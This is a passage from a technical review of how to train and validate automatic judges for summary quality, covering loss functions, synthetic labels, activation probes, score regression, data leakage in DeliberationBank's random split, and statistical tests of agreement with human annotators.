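The basic Bradley-Terry loss also requires a winner, so it can't use ties, and it ignores the difference between "slightly better" and "much better". *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) points out that discarding ties wastes data, and instead turns each label into a target probability. A tie becomes 0.5, for example, so the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) keeps the winner but gives more weight to strong preferences, citing earlier evidence that this "scaled" loss works better than the basic one.

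Ordinal regression goes further and predicts the probability of every possible answer. It places a series of thresholds along the line of score differences and learns their positions from the data. Five possible answers need four thresholds. Suppose training has put them at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, and the judge scores summary A 0.8 higher than summary B. The probability that the answer falls below a given threshold is sigmoid(threshold − 0.8), and subtracting neighbouring values gives the probability of each answer:

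| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| B is much better | 0.06 |
| B is slightly better | 0.16 |
| About the same | 0.21 |
| A is slightly better | 0.34 |
| A is much better | 0.23 |

If the annotator chose "A is slightly better", the loss is −log 0.34, or about 1.07. Because the thresholds can move, the steps between answers don't have to be equally large. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) applies this approach to seven-level preference labels, learning the thresholds together with the scores. The approach also works for ratings, using the score of one summary instead of the difference between two summaries' scores.

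The choice of loss depends mainly on the labels and on how the scores will be used. Regression suits ratings, and it produces scores that users can interpret without a second summary to compare. Bradley-Terry suits simple choices between two summaries when only the order matters. Ordinal regression best suits graded answers such as DeliberationBank's, though it needs a few extra parameters.

Neither kind of loss has been consistently better in experiments. Böhm and colleagues trained six neural judges with each kind of loss on the same ratings, and the pairwise loss gave a higher Spearman correlation every time, though by only 0.007 to 0.059. Later work on reward models for chatbots favors alternatives to the Bradley-Terry pairwise loss. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that regression beat Bradley-Terry by a large margin across the models it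 tested, though the gap was much smaller for the stronger models. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), ordinary classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry models. The choice of loss probably matters less than the quality of the labels and the base model.

A judge can be trained on both ratings and comparisons. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) added comparisons to an existing set of ratings and combined regression with Bradley-Terry training. The resulting model ranked first of more than 140 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, in October 2024. DeliberationJudge could similarly use regression for the ratings and an ordinal loss for the comparisons. The encoder would process both summaries in a pair during training, but afterwards it could still score one at a time, so the benchmark would take no more compute to run.

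### Is a smaller model really better?

Zhu and colleagues tried several other base models on the same data. The table gives the Spearman correlation of each one's scores with human labels:

| Base model and method | Representativeness | Informativeness | Neutrality | Policy approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3-base, regression | 0.470 | 0.444 | 0.492 | 0.381 |
| DeBERTaV3-large, regression | 0.162 | 0.203 | 0.125 | 0.162 |
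| Longformer-base, regression | 0.098 | 0.219 | 0.156 | 0.125 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, regression | 0.136 | 0.249 | 0.205 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-4B, regression | 0.197 | 0.218 | 0.207 | 0.188 |
| Qwen3-4B, writing scores as text | 0.289 | 0.157 | 0.188 | 0.244 |

Longformer is an encoder designed for long documents, and the Qwen3 models are decoders. Zhu and colleagues conclude that DeBERTaV3-base best balances capacity with the ability to generalize. This is possible, because with only 3,600 training instances, a large model has more room to memorize individual labels, including their errors.

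DeBERTaV3-base is far ahead of every other model in the table, including DeBERTaV3-large. Size doesn't easily explain this lead. Longformer-base is also small, but it has the lowest score for representativeness, and among the decoders with a regression head, the one with 4 billion parameters did about as well as the one with 0.6 billion. The advantage of encoders over decoders doesn't explain much either, since DeBERTaV3-large and Longformer are also encoders.

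Other research also makes the result surprising. Stiennon and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily with size. SEAHORSE trained mT5 models with 1.2 billion and 13 billion parameters, and the larger one had the higher correlation on all six questions, by 0.04 to 0.12. Bakker and colleagues built a 1.4-billion-parameter version of their whole system that did well, but people preferred the statements from the 70-billion version 59% of the time. SEAHORSE had far more labels than DeliberationBank's 3,600, so size may help less, or not at all, with so few. That could explain a small drop from DeBERTaV3-base to DeBERTaV3-large, but a fall from 0.470 to 0.162 looks more like a training failure.

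Large models are easy to train badly on small datasets. Stiennon and colleagues tried at least seven learning rates for each reward model, and the rate they chose for the 6.7-billion-parameter model was a third of the rate for the 1.3-billion one. They also trained each model with 3 to 10 random seeds and kept the best run, because the starting weights of the added layer and the order of the data affected the result. Zhu and colleagues report that they searched for good settings for the alternative encoders, but not which settings they tried, how many seeds they used or how much the results varied, so a reader can't rule out that DeBERTaV3-large had an unlucky run.

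Having Qwen3-4B write its scores as text, instead of using a regression head, raised the correlation for representativeness from 0.197 to 0.289 but lowered it for informativeness and neutrality. In *ALMA*, Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues (2024) had their judge write scores because they thought this needed less training data. It probably needs less because a regression head starts from random weights, whereas a language model has already learned how to write numbers and what a high mark means.

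Yasunaga and colleagues fine-tuned their judge on 4,000 human-labelled examples, close to the number that Zhu and colleagues had. A judge that writes only whole numbers produces many ties, so they averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it. If the model gives a 20% probability to 3, 50% to 4 and 30% to 5, the score is 4.1. This averaging raised their judge's result on RewardBench by 17 points. Zhu and colleagues describe no such step for Qwen3-4B, so its result may understate what a fine-tuned decoder can do.

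The strongest reason to doubt the larger models' training is that some models did better without fine-tuning. GPT-5, with five worked examples in its prompt, scored 0.372 for representativeness on this task, while GPT-4.1, which Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned on the full training set, scored 0.29. The models differ, but training on a few thousand relevant labels should help a capable model, and here it seems to have helped less than putting five examples in a prompt.

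The random data split may also have helped DeBERTaV3-base. Six people graded each summary, and the researchers split the instances at random, so the judge had probably seen many of the test summaries during training with other people's labels. This can't be the whole explanation, because the other models could have benefited in the same way.

The comparison is therefore good evidence that a small encoder can learn this task, but weak evidence that a larger one can't. Checking each model's correlation with its own training labels would help explain the larger model's low score. If DeBERTaV3-large also scores close to 0.16 on those labels, it never learned the task and needs better settings. If it scores close to 1, it memorized the labels and needs more data or fewer training steps. Training each encoder again with five or ten seeds would take little compute and would show whether the gap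 between the base and large versions is real.

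## What can be done when human labels are few?

Zhu and colleagues needed 4,500 annotators to label DeliberationBank. An evaluator with only a few hundred labels has to get the rest of the information from a larger model. The evaluator can use the larger model to label the training data, fit a simple statistical model to its internal activations, or prompt it for scores and correct them with a regression.

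### Labels from a larger model

A synthetic label is a score given by a large model, which researchers call the teacher, instead of a person. OmniScore, for example, is a judge trained entirely on synthetic labels. Alam and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 563,539 texts in 107 languages on OmniScore's four dimensions, using a scale from 1 to 5. They trained encoders on 539,015 of these texts and used the rest to choose the best version of each encoder. About 41% of the training texts were translations and 18% were summaries.

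The design is close to DeliberationJudge's, but each dimension has its own regression head, and a stretched sigmoid keeps each score on the rating scale:

score = 1 + 4 / (1 + e^(−z))

An output z of 0 therefore becomes a 3. Training minimizes the squared error and runs for five epochs. This takes about 168,000 weight updates, 25 times as many as DeliberationJudge had.

People rated only the 8,617 test items. The best encoder, mxbai-large, was off by 0.78 points on average and came within one point of the human rating 74% of the time. It did worst on summaries, where its average error was 1.09 points, compared with 0.61 to 0.86 on the other four tasks. A prompted Gemini model did better there.

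The teacher may be responsible for much of that error. These are the average scores for summaries of BBC news articles in the training and test sets:

| | Informativeness | Clarity | Plausibility | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, training summaries | 1.62 | 4.31 | 4.58 | 3.15 |
| People, test summaries | 4.24 | 4.15 | 4.41 | 4.21 |
| Difference | 2.62 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 1.06 |

The four differences average 1.00. If the encoder gave the test summaries the same average scores that GPT-4.1 gave the training summaries, its error would be at least 1.00 however well it ranked them. Its actual error was 1.09. This is only a rough check, because GPT-4.1 and the annotators scored different summaries. The same calculation for question answering gives 0.77, more than the actual error of 0.66.

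Alam and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's labels with human ratings on a subset of the data and report agreement of 0.90, but they used the same lenient index as for their annotators. The figure also combines all tasks, so agreement could be much lower on one dimension of one task.

Synthetic labels are safer when the question has a right answer. *BERT-as-a-Judge* collected answers from 36 language models to questions from 15 benchmarks, and used an Nvidia model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, to mark each answer as correct or incorrect by comparing it with a reference answer. It then trained an encoder with 210 million parameters on about a million of these triplets of question, answer and reference. Eleven people also labelled a sample of the answers, and their 3,212 labels matched Nemotron's 97.5% of the time.

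The encoder's accuracy was 97.7% on multiple-choice questions, 93.9% on mathematics and 89.2% on questions about a passage. Nemotron also supplied the labels for these tests, so the figures measure agreement with the teacher. Agreement with people could be somewhat lower. If the encoder differs from Nemotron on 2.3% of multiple-choice answers, and Nemotron differs from people on 2.5%, the encoder could differ from people on as many as 4.8%. For questions about a passage, the same reasoning gives an upper limit of 13.3%.

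The encoder did about as well on multiple-choice questions and mathematics with 100,000 labels as with a million, and training took 2 GPU-hours instead of 20. More data clearly helped only on questions about a passage, which require more than matching an answer to a reference.

The researchers leave applying their method to summaries for future work, so these results are little evidence of how well it would work there. People agreed with Nemotron on 97.5% of answers, but Stiennon and colleagues' trained labelers agreed with one another on only 72% of summary comparisons. When people disagree this often, no teacher can match their preferences anywhere near 97.5% of the time.

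### What the judge inherits from its teacher

A synthetic label can be written as

label = T + B + E

where T is the score that people would give on average, B is the teacher's consistent bias for texts of that kind, and E is random error. Random errors partly cancel out over a large training set. The bias does not, because it recurs in every similar example, and the trained judge learns it along with everything else.

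This may help explain why adding more GPT-4 evaluations did not reliably improve the judge that Hu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained on them in *Training an LLM-as-a-Judge Model*. They attribute this to flaws in the generated data, and suggest filtering it rather than simply collecting more.

Large models tend to favour their own writing, and a judge trained on their labels can pick up the same preference, which is an especially awkward bias for a benchmark. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to choose the better of two answers. One copy was trained on GPT-4's labels and explanations, the other on GPT-3.5's. The researchers then tested both on pairs in which GPT-4 had written the worse answer because it had been told to include errors or wander off topic.

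The copy trained by GPT-4 chose correctly in only 18.2% of these pairs, compared with 26.9% for the copy trained by GPT-3.5. Guessing would have scored 50%, so both copies tended to prefer the polished but flawed answers. The difference between the copies is better evidence of an inherited preference than the low scores themselves. This difference would be easy to miss in ordinary testing, because the copy trained by GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often on two standard benchmarks (70.0% against 69.5%, and 58.3% against 56.5%).

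To find out how the preference was passed on, Liu and colleagues repeated the training using only examples where the two teachers had chosen the same answer. A gap of 5.0 percentage points remained, down from 8.7, so the written explanations probably carried part of the bias. OmniScore's encoders learn only from scores, so they can't pick up bias from explanations, but they could still pick it up from the scores.

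Benchmark designers should therefore be cautious about using a judge trained on GPT-4.1's labels to compare OpenAI's summarizers with others. It would help to check the judge's scores against a few hundred human ratings of summaries from both OpenAI's and other developers' models. If the judge overrated OpenAI's summaries relative to the others, its ranking of the summarizers would need correcting.

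### Reading a larger model's activations

When a large model grades a summary, it computes a long vector at every layer before it outputs a score. These vectors, called activations, may contain information about quality that a single digit from 1 to 5 leaves out. A probe is a simple statistical model that predicts human ratings from the activations. Fitting it doesn't change the large model's weights.

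Haldar and colleagues fitted probes to two models of about 27 billion parameters, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, using the expert ratings in SummEval. They prompted each model to rate a summary on one criterion and recorded the activations just before it gave its score. In Gemma 3, they took a vector of 5,376 numbers from layer 53 of 62. A separate network, a sparse autoencoder, converted this vector into 16,384 features, nearly all of them zero for any given summary. For each criterion, they kept the 42 to 87 features that were active unusually often for summaries experts had rated highly or for those they had rated poorly. They then fitted an ordinal regression to these features.

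The researchers trained the probes on 1,280 summaries and tested them on the other 320. The table shows agreement with the experts' median rating, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The "refitted" columns show a control, a regression fitted to the same 1,280 expert ratings that uses only the probabilities the model assigned to the scores 1 to 5.

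| Criterion | Gemma 3, stated score | Gemma 3, refitted | Gemma 3, probe | Qwen 3.5, stated score | Qwen 3.5, refitted | Qwen 3.5, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.500 | 0.511 | 0.681 | 0.590 | 0.521 | 0.683 |
| Consistency | 0.639 | 0.537 | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.565 | 0.694 |
| Fluency | −0.419 | 0.380 | 0.558 | −0.106 | 0.392 | 0.600 |
| Relevance | 0.480 | 0.411 | 0.538 | 0.521 | 0.355 | 0.592 |

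Most of the large improvement on fluency comes from correcting Gemma 3's scores, which are generally lower than the experts'. Refitting the model's output probabilities to the experts' scale raises alpha from −0.419 to 0.380, about four-fifths of the total improvement, and the activations account for the rest. Coherence provides stronger evidence for probes, because refitting the output hardly helps Gemma 3 there, while the probe raises alpha by 0.18 over the model's stated score.

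Gemma 3's probe did worse than its stated score on consistency. It may have had too few bad examples to learn from, since only 125 of the 1,280 training summaries had a median consistency rating of 3 or below. But fluency had even fewer, at 120, and Qwen 3.5's probe beat its stated score on consistency with the same data. The gains on relevance are also small enough that they could be due to chance. Evaluators should check each criterion separately before replacing a stated score with a probe.

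Without the sparse autoencoder, probes on Gemma 3's full vector did almost as well on coherence (0.679) and slightly better on fluency (0.581). A model using 13 surface properties such as length and punctuation never exceeded an alpha of 0.138, so the probes were detecting more than these properties.

Haldar and colleagues offer probes as a way to diagnose a prompted judge, not to replace it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BoRP*, use one as the judge itself, scoring how satisfied users are with their conversations with a chatbot. They append a positive prompt and a negative prompt to the same conversation and subtract the resulting vectors:

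v = h(conversation + positive prompt) − h(conversation + negative prompt)

The two vectors share much of their information about topic and wording, so the subtraction removes it. A regression then finds five directions in v that vary most closely with human scores and uses them to predict a score from 1 to 5.

With 700 expert-labelled conversations, this method reached an alpha of 0.80 on Qwen3-14B. Prompting the same model to write a score reached 0.62, and prompting the larger Qwen3-Max reached 0.73. Most conversations had middling scores, so the training data needed balancing. Without a step that gave more weight to unusual conversations, the probe's alpha fell to 0.62, the same as prompting Qwen3-14B.

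Probes are cheaper than prompted judges because the large model reads the text but doesn't write a reply. Sun and colleagues put the cost of judging 100,000 conversations at $4 for a probe on an 8-billion-parameter model, $28 for prompting a 14-billion-parameter model and $124 for Qwen3-Max. The probe agreed with people as well as Qwen3-Max did. Changing the underlying model is also easy, and moving from Qwen2.5-14B to Qwen3-14B raised alpha from 0.69 to 0.80 with the same 700 labels.

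Summaries may be harder to score this way. The experts in this study agreed unusually well, with an alpha above 0.90, so the probe had very consistent labels to learn from. Conversations also contain clues that summaries lack, such as a user complaining or repeating a question, and Sun and colleagues warn that the method may work less well without this kind of feedback.

Their method processes a conversation once and reuses the result for several scoring questions, which would suit DeliberationBank. DeliberationJudge has to process the summary again for each of the 300 opinions. A decoder could process the summary once and then add each opinion separately, because a decoder's vectors for earlier text don't depend on what follows.

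Researchers can also combine probes with synthetic labels. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the internal states of models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to predict scores from the much larger DeepSeek-V3, usually with fewer than 100 examples for each score. The probes predicted those scores much better than prompting the small models did. But the tests also used DeepSeek-V3's scores as the standard, so they don't show how well the probes agree with people. The texts were also solutions to mathematics and science problems, not summaries.

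### Correcting a prompted judge's scores

Probes require access to a model's activations, which companies that sell access to their models generally don't provide. A regression can instead use what a prompted judge writes. Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative LLM Judges*, ask a judge for an explanation and a score, then predict the human score from both. Their least-squares version is

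predicted score = θ · φ(e) + w × b + c

where b is the judge's score, e is its explanation and φ(e) is a vector that represents the explanation's meaning. Fitting the regression to human ratings sets the weights θ and w and the constant c. If θ and c are 0 and w is 1, the formula returns the judge's original score, so the regression can always fall back on the judge it started from.

The vector φ(e) has 4,096 numbers, more than the number of human labels in some of the experiments. Ordinary least squares could then fit the training labels perfectly and fail on new ones. To prevent this, the method adds a penalty for large weights to the squared error:

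loss = Σ(predicted score − human score)² + γ × (sum of squared weights)

Cross-validation sets γ to the value that works best when the regression is repeatedly fitted on four-fifths of the labels and tested on the remaining fifth.

Sahoo and colleagues tested this on summaries from TL;DR that people had rated from 1 to 7. They used 859 ratings for training and about 6,300 for testing:

| Judge | Mean squared error | Spearman correlation |
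|---|---|---|
| Prometheus, 7 billion parameters | 6.346 | 0.315 |
| Prometheus with regression | 2.626 | 0.292 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 4.697 | 0.212 |
| Llama 3.1 with regression | 2.700 | 0.176 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 5.143 | 0.476 |

The regression cut the error by more than half for Prometheus, a model already trained to grade text, but made both judges slightly worse at ranking summaries. Prometheus gave 27% of the summaries a 1, while people gave a 1 to fewer than 4%. Much of the error came from using the scale differently from people, and a regression can correct that without learning much about which summaries are better.

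Based on the published counts of human ratings, a judge that gave every summary the average human rating would have a mean squared error of about 2.87. The error of Prometheus with regression is only 9% lower. Its scores, rounded to whole numbers, also range only from 3 to 6, although the most common human rating was 7.

The regression still had a lower error than the original judges when it learned from only 86 ratings. This helps anyone who needs scores on the human scale, but giving every summary the average of those 86 ratings would probably have achieved most of that reduction. The 70-billion-parameter model was much better at ranking summaries, even with no labels.

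Training on comparisons may help more with ranking. In another version, the regression uses the judge's explanations and scores for two answers to predict which one is better. On a dataset of deliberately flawed answers, this raised Prometheus's accuracy from 64.8% to 78.3%. On a second dataset, accuracy was 71.1%, compared with 70.7% for asking Prometheus to compare the answers directly. Neither dataset was about summaries.

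The method adds about 25% to the time needed to write the explanation. It doesn't need the judge's own activations, because vectors from a small separate model predicted ratings about as well. It can therefore also be used with judges available only through a paid service.

### Choosing an approach

The three approaches use human labels for different purposes:

| Approach | Human labels in these studies | What has to run for each score | What the human labels decide |
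|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder trained on synthetic labels | None for training; 3,212 to 8,617 for checking | A small encoder | Whether the teacher's standard is acceptable |
| Probe | 700 to 1,280 for training | A large model, which reads but doesn't write | Which of the model's activations count as signs of quality |
| Regression on a prompted judge | 86 to 859 for training | A large model, which writes an explanation | Mainly how the judge's scores map onto the human scale |

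With about 100 labels, it is sensible to choose the strongest affordable prompted judge and use the labels to check it, adding a regression if the scores need to match a human scale. With several hundred labels, a probe is worth trying if the large model's activations are available and some labels are left over for testing. Synthetic labels make most sense when there are so many texts that only a small encoder is affordable. The teacher model that produces these labels should first agree well with people on the specific task and criteria, since the encoder will learn to score as the teacher does.

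DeliberationBank needs a small encoder because it has so many summaries to score. GPT-5 would have been a doubtful source of training labels for that encoder, since its representativeness scores matched human labels less closely than DeliberationJudge's did. Representativeness also depends on whether a particular person feels that a summary reflects their view, which a synthetic label can only estimate.

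## How should a judge be tested against people?

Researchers measure a judge's agreement with people at two levels, because a judge can agree with people about individual summaries and still rank the summarizers wrongly, and the reverse can also happen. Item-level agreement is how well the judge's scores match human scores on single summaries, or on pairs of an opinion and a summary. System-level agreement is how well the judge's ranking of the summarizers by average score matches the human ranking.

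### Single summaries and whole summarizers

Suppose three summarizers each write a summary on the same four questions, and people and two judges score every summary from 1 to 5. All the numbers are invented:

| Summarizer | People | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 4, 3, 2 (average 3.5) | 4, 3, 2, 1 (average 2.5) | 3, 5, 2, 4 (average 3.5) |
| B | 5, 4, 2, 1 (average 3.0) | 5, 4, 2, 1 (average 3.0) | 4, 1, 5, 2 (average 3.0) |
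| C | 4, 3, 2, 1 (average 2.5) | 5, 4, 3, 2 (average 3.5) | 2, 4, 1, 3 (average 2.5) |

Across the 12 summaries, Judge X's scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.82 with people's scores, and Judge Y's only 0.09. But Judge Y ranks the three summarizers in the same order as people do, while Judge X reverses people's ranking. Judge Y makes large errors, but they cancel out in each summarizer's average. Averaging doesn't remove Judge X's smaller errors because they always favour C over A.

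The first question produced good summaries and the last produced bad ones, whoever wrote them. Judge X's correlation is high because its scores follow this pattern. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, use an item-level measure that removes this advantage by correlating the scores separately for each source text and then averaging the correlations. On this measure, Judge X's correlation drops to −0.50 and Judge Y's rises to 0.29.

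Zhu and colleagues appear to pool all ten questions when they calculate DeliberationJudge's item-level correlations. Some questions in their benchmark produce higher scores than others, so part of the judge's agreement with people may come from differences between topics, such as tipping and influencers, rather than between summaries on the same topic. Calculating the correlation within each question would remove that part.

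System-level agreement is usually higher than agreement within articles, because averaging reduces random error. In SummEval, the correlation between ROUGE and human scores is about 0.3 within articles and about 0.6 across summarizers. The higher figure is much less certain, because it comes from only 16 summarizers.

### How wide are the intervals?

Deutsch and colleagues measured this uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the data with replacement and recalculates the correlation. The middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval. A researcher can resample the source texts, the summarizers or both.

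To find out which method works best, they split the summarizers and texts of three datasets into halves, calculated a 95% interval from one half, and checked whether it contained the system-level correlation in the other. A good interval should contain it about 95% of the time. The intervals contained it 58 to 70% of the time when only the texts were resampled, 76 to 81% when only the summarizers were, and 82 to 98% when both were. Resampling both is therefore the safest choice for applying a judge to new summarizers and new texts.

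The resulting intervals are very wide. For ROUGE-2, which counts shared two-word phrases, the interval on SummEval runs from −0.09 to 0.84. These are values of Kendall's τ. When there are no ties, τ is the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. ROUGE-2 could therefore misorder anywhere from 9% to 54% of summarizer pairs.

BERTScore, like ROUGE, is poor at separating similar summarizers. It compares a summary with a reference using an encoder's vectors. In a 2022 follow-up, Deutsch and colleagues found that its τ was 0.77 over all pairs of summarizers in SummEval, but only 0.42 for the 20% of pairs with the closest BERTScores. Including very weak summarizers in a test can therefore make a judge look better at separating the leading ones than it is.

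A small judge can reduce one source of uncertainty by scoring every test article. When the researchers averaged automatic scores over all 11,490 test articles instead of the 100 that people had rated, the confidence intervals became 51% narrower on SummEval and 16% narrower on a second dataset. The human averages still came from only 100 articles and were noisy. The researchers recommend focusing new human effort on direct comparisons between summarizers of similar quality.

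### Has the judge already met the test summaries?

A test on new examples is fair only if the judge couldn't have learned the answers in training. DeliberationBank's random split makes that doubtful. For each test annotation, there are five annotations of the same summary by other people, and each of those had an 80% chance of landing in the training set. The chance that none of the five did is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, so a test set of 900 would be expected to contain about 0.3 annotations of summaries that don't appear in the training set.

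DeliberationJudge was almost certainly trained on nearly every test summary, typically with scores from four other annotators. Each summary also appears as the second summary in other annotators' comparisons, which adds to this exposure. A prompted judge has not been trained on these labels, so testing both kinds of judge on this split favours the trained one.

The published design suggests this leakage but does not confirm it. Zhu and colleagues describe the split only as random. Their code, which they promise to release on publication, would show whether they kept each summary's annotations together.

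The judge can't simply look up the answers, because every test annotation comes with a new person's opinion. But it can learn that a particular summary tends to get high marks. Suppose differences between summaries account for a share v of the variance in ratings, and a judge does nothing except output the average of the k training ratings for the same summary. Its expected correlation with a new rating is

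v / √(v + (1 − v)/k)

With four training ratings per summary, this gives 0.18 if v is 0.1, 0.32 if v is 0.2 and 0.44 if v is 0.3. DeliberationJudge's correlations range from 0.38 to 0.49 across the four dimensions. Memorized averages could therefore explain a little of its performance or most of it, depending on v, which anyone with the data could calculate in minutes.

Training the same encoder on the random split and on a grouped split, with several seeds each, would show how much of the correlation depends on test summaries having also appeared in training. A grouped split keeps all annotations of one summary on the same side, so 600 summaries could supply 3,600 training annotations and the other 150 could supply 900 test annotations, the same numbers as before. The three summaries produced from each set of opinions may be near-duplicates, so they should also stay together. About a third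 of the comparisons would then link a training summary to a test summary, and the researchers could drop those comparison labels and keep the ratings.

A stricter test would hold out one summarizer at a time, to check whether the judge can score summaries from a model that wasn't in its training data. The judge must do this whenever someone adds a new summarizer to the benchmark. Holding out whole questions would also be stricter, and would test how well the judge scores summaries on new topics, where Zhu and colleagues found much weaker agreement.

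Haldar and colleagues also used an ungrouped split when they trained probes on SummEval, so the same article or summarizer could appear in both training and test data. They acknowledge this risk, but grouping would have left too few examples at some rating levels. They report that the article explains almost none of the variance in expert ratings, but the summarizer explains up to 31%. A probe that only identified which summarizer wrote each text could therefore reach a correlation of √0.31, or about 0.56.

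The only evidence on this problem is indirect. In an appendix, a model based on 13 surface properties agreed with the experts far less than the probes did, so crude stylistic shortcuts probably do not explain the probes' success. But the activations of a 27-billion-parameter model could contain cues to the summarizer's identity that these 13 properties miss. Ruling that out would require testing the probes on summarizers left out of their training data.

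### DeliberationJudge's ranking of five summarizers

Zhu and colleagues also tested system-level agreement, using the five summarizers whose outputs people had graded. They describe the result as strong rank alignment. With five items, though, there are only 120 possible orderings, so it is easy to work out how often chance would do as well:

| Dimension | Spearman correlation | Orderings at least this close to the human one | Exact two-sided p-value |
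|---|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | 0.60 | 21 of 120 | 0.35 |
| Average of all four | 0.70 | 14 of 120 | 0.23 |
| Neutrality | 0.90 | 5 of 120 | 0.083 |
| Policy approval | 0.90 | 5 of 120 | 0.083 |
| Informativeness | 1.00 | 1 of 120 | 0.017 |

The p-value is the probability that a random ordering would agree with the human one, or with its reverse, at least this closely. Only informativeness has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. A standard correction for testing four dimensions lowers the threshold to 0.0125. The test was too small for any judge to meet that threshold, because with five summarizers even a perfect ranking has a p-value of 0.017.

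The human ranking is uncertain too. The test set has about 180 annotations per summarizer. If ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two summarizers' averages has a standard error of about 0.11 points. On the full benchmark, DeliberationJudge scores GPT-5 only 0.003 higher than Claude Opus 4, or about 0.02 points on the rating scale. If the true gap is that small, the human ratings could easily put either model first.

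Leakage is also possible here because the training set has about 720 annotations for each of the five summarizers, enough for the judge to learn each one's style and typical score. Even if the judge ranked these five perfectly, that would not show that it could rank any of the benchmark's other 13 summarizers, which people never graded.

A bootstrap can't make up for having only five summarizers, because a random draw of five with replacement contains 3.4 different ones on average, and a correlation over three or four summarizers means very little. Spreading the same 4,500 annotations over all 18 summarizers would work much better. Each would still have 250 annotations, and a rank correlation of about 0.47 would be significant at the 0.05 level. With cross-validation, every annotation could be used for testing. The researchers would train a judge on four-fifths of the summaries, score the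 remaining fifth, and rotate until every summary had a score from a judge that had not been trained on it.

To estimate a confidence interval for the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores, researchers could draw questions and summarizers with replacement, keep all the annotations that belong to each draw, and recalculate the correlation several thousand times. Resampling individual annotations would make the interval too narrow, because annotations of the same summary are not independent.

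Comparing two judges requires a different test, since their confidence intervals can overlap even when one is reliably better. Deutsch and colleagues recommend a permutation test. It puts both judges' scores on the same scale, randomly swaps them for about half the summaries, and recalculates the difference between the judges' correlations with people. If random swapping rarely produces a difference as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation for the real difference. In their simulations, this test detected real differences more often than a bootstrap.

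### Simple baselines and ties

A correlation of 0.48 is hard to interpret without knowing what a trivial method would achieve on the same data. For DeliberationBank, useful baselines would predict a summary's score from the average training score for its question, from its length alone, or from its summarizer's average training score. If the split is ungrouped, so that the same summary can appear in both training and test data, that summary's own average training score should be a fourth baseline. None of these requires a language model, and a trained judge should clearly beat them all.

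The test should also account for length, because people may prefer longer summaries. A partial correlation measures the agreement that remains after controlling for length. If length had a correlation of 0.5 with both the judge's scores and the human scores, a correlation of 0.48 between the two sets of scores would fall to 0.31.

Ties affect the results in a less obvious way, because they are common in people's whole-number ratings but rare in a judge's decimal scores. The version of Kendall's τ that Deutsch and colleagues use, called τ-b, takes this into account:

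τ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + T)(P + Q + U))

P is the number of pairs that the judge and people order the same way, and Q is the number they order differently. T counts pairs tied only in the judge's scores, and U counts pairs tied only in the human scores. Suppose people give five summaries scores of 5, 4, 4, 3 and 3, and the judge orders every untied pair correctly. Then P is 8, U is 2, and τ is 8/√80, or 0.89, so the judge can't reach 1 even though it has made no mistakes. Rounding the judge's scores to whole numbers would create more ties and could move τ in either direction, so a fair comparison has to treat every judge's scores the same way.

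### Is the judge as good as another annotator?

Correlations don't show whether a judge is good enough to use in place of people. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, address this by asking whether the judge matches a group of annotators as well as one of its own members does. They designed the test for prompted judges, but it works for any judge that outputs scores. It needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items:

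1. Set aside one annotator. For each summary, measure how far the judge's score is from the remaining annotators' scores, using the root mean squared error, and do the same for the annotator set aside. If the others gave 3 and 4, a judge's score of 3.4 is off by 0.51 and an annotator's score of 5 is off by 1.58, so the judge is closer.
2. Calculate the share of summaries on which the judge is at least as close as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator is at least as close as the judge. Ties count towards both. If the judge is closer on 52 summaries out of 100, the annotator is closer on 33 and they tie on 15, the shares are 0.67 and 0.48.
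3. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's share is significantly greater than the annotator's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the lower cost of the judge. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. With an ε of 0.1, the p-value in this example is about 0.001.
4. Repeat the process for every annotator and correct the p-values for the number of tests.
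5. Pass the judge if it beats at least half of the annotators.

On SummEval, none of six prompted models passed without examples in the prompt. In a smaller experiment with three experts and 100 items at a time, adding four examples let GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro pass on average. The examples seem to have helped mainly by making the models use the scale more like the experts did.

The test can favor a judge that correlates poorly with the experts. In the same data, without examples, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model was at least as close as an expert on 62% of items, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Yet Mistral's correlation with the experts was only 0.12, against 0.54 for GPT-4o. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to imbalanced ratings. When most summaries get similar marks, a judge can stay close to people's scores without telling good summaries from bad ones. They also prove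 that a judge that always output the annotators' average would get a perfect share of 1. Training with squared error pulls scores towards the average, so a regression judge may have an advantage that has little to do with recognizing quality. Running a constant score through the same test would show how large that advantage is.

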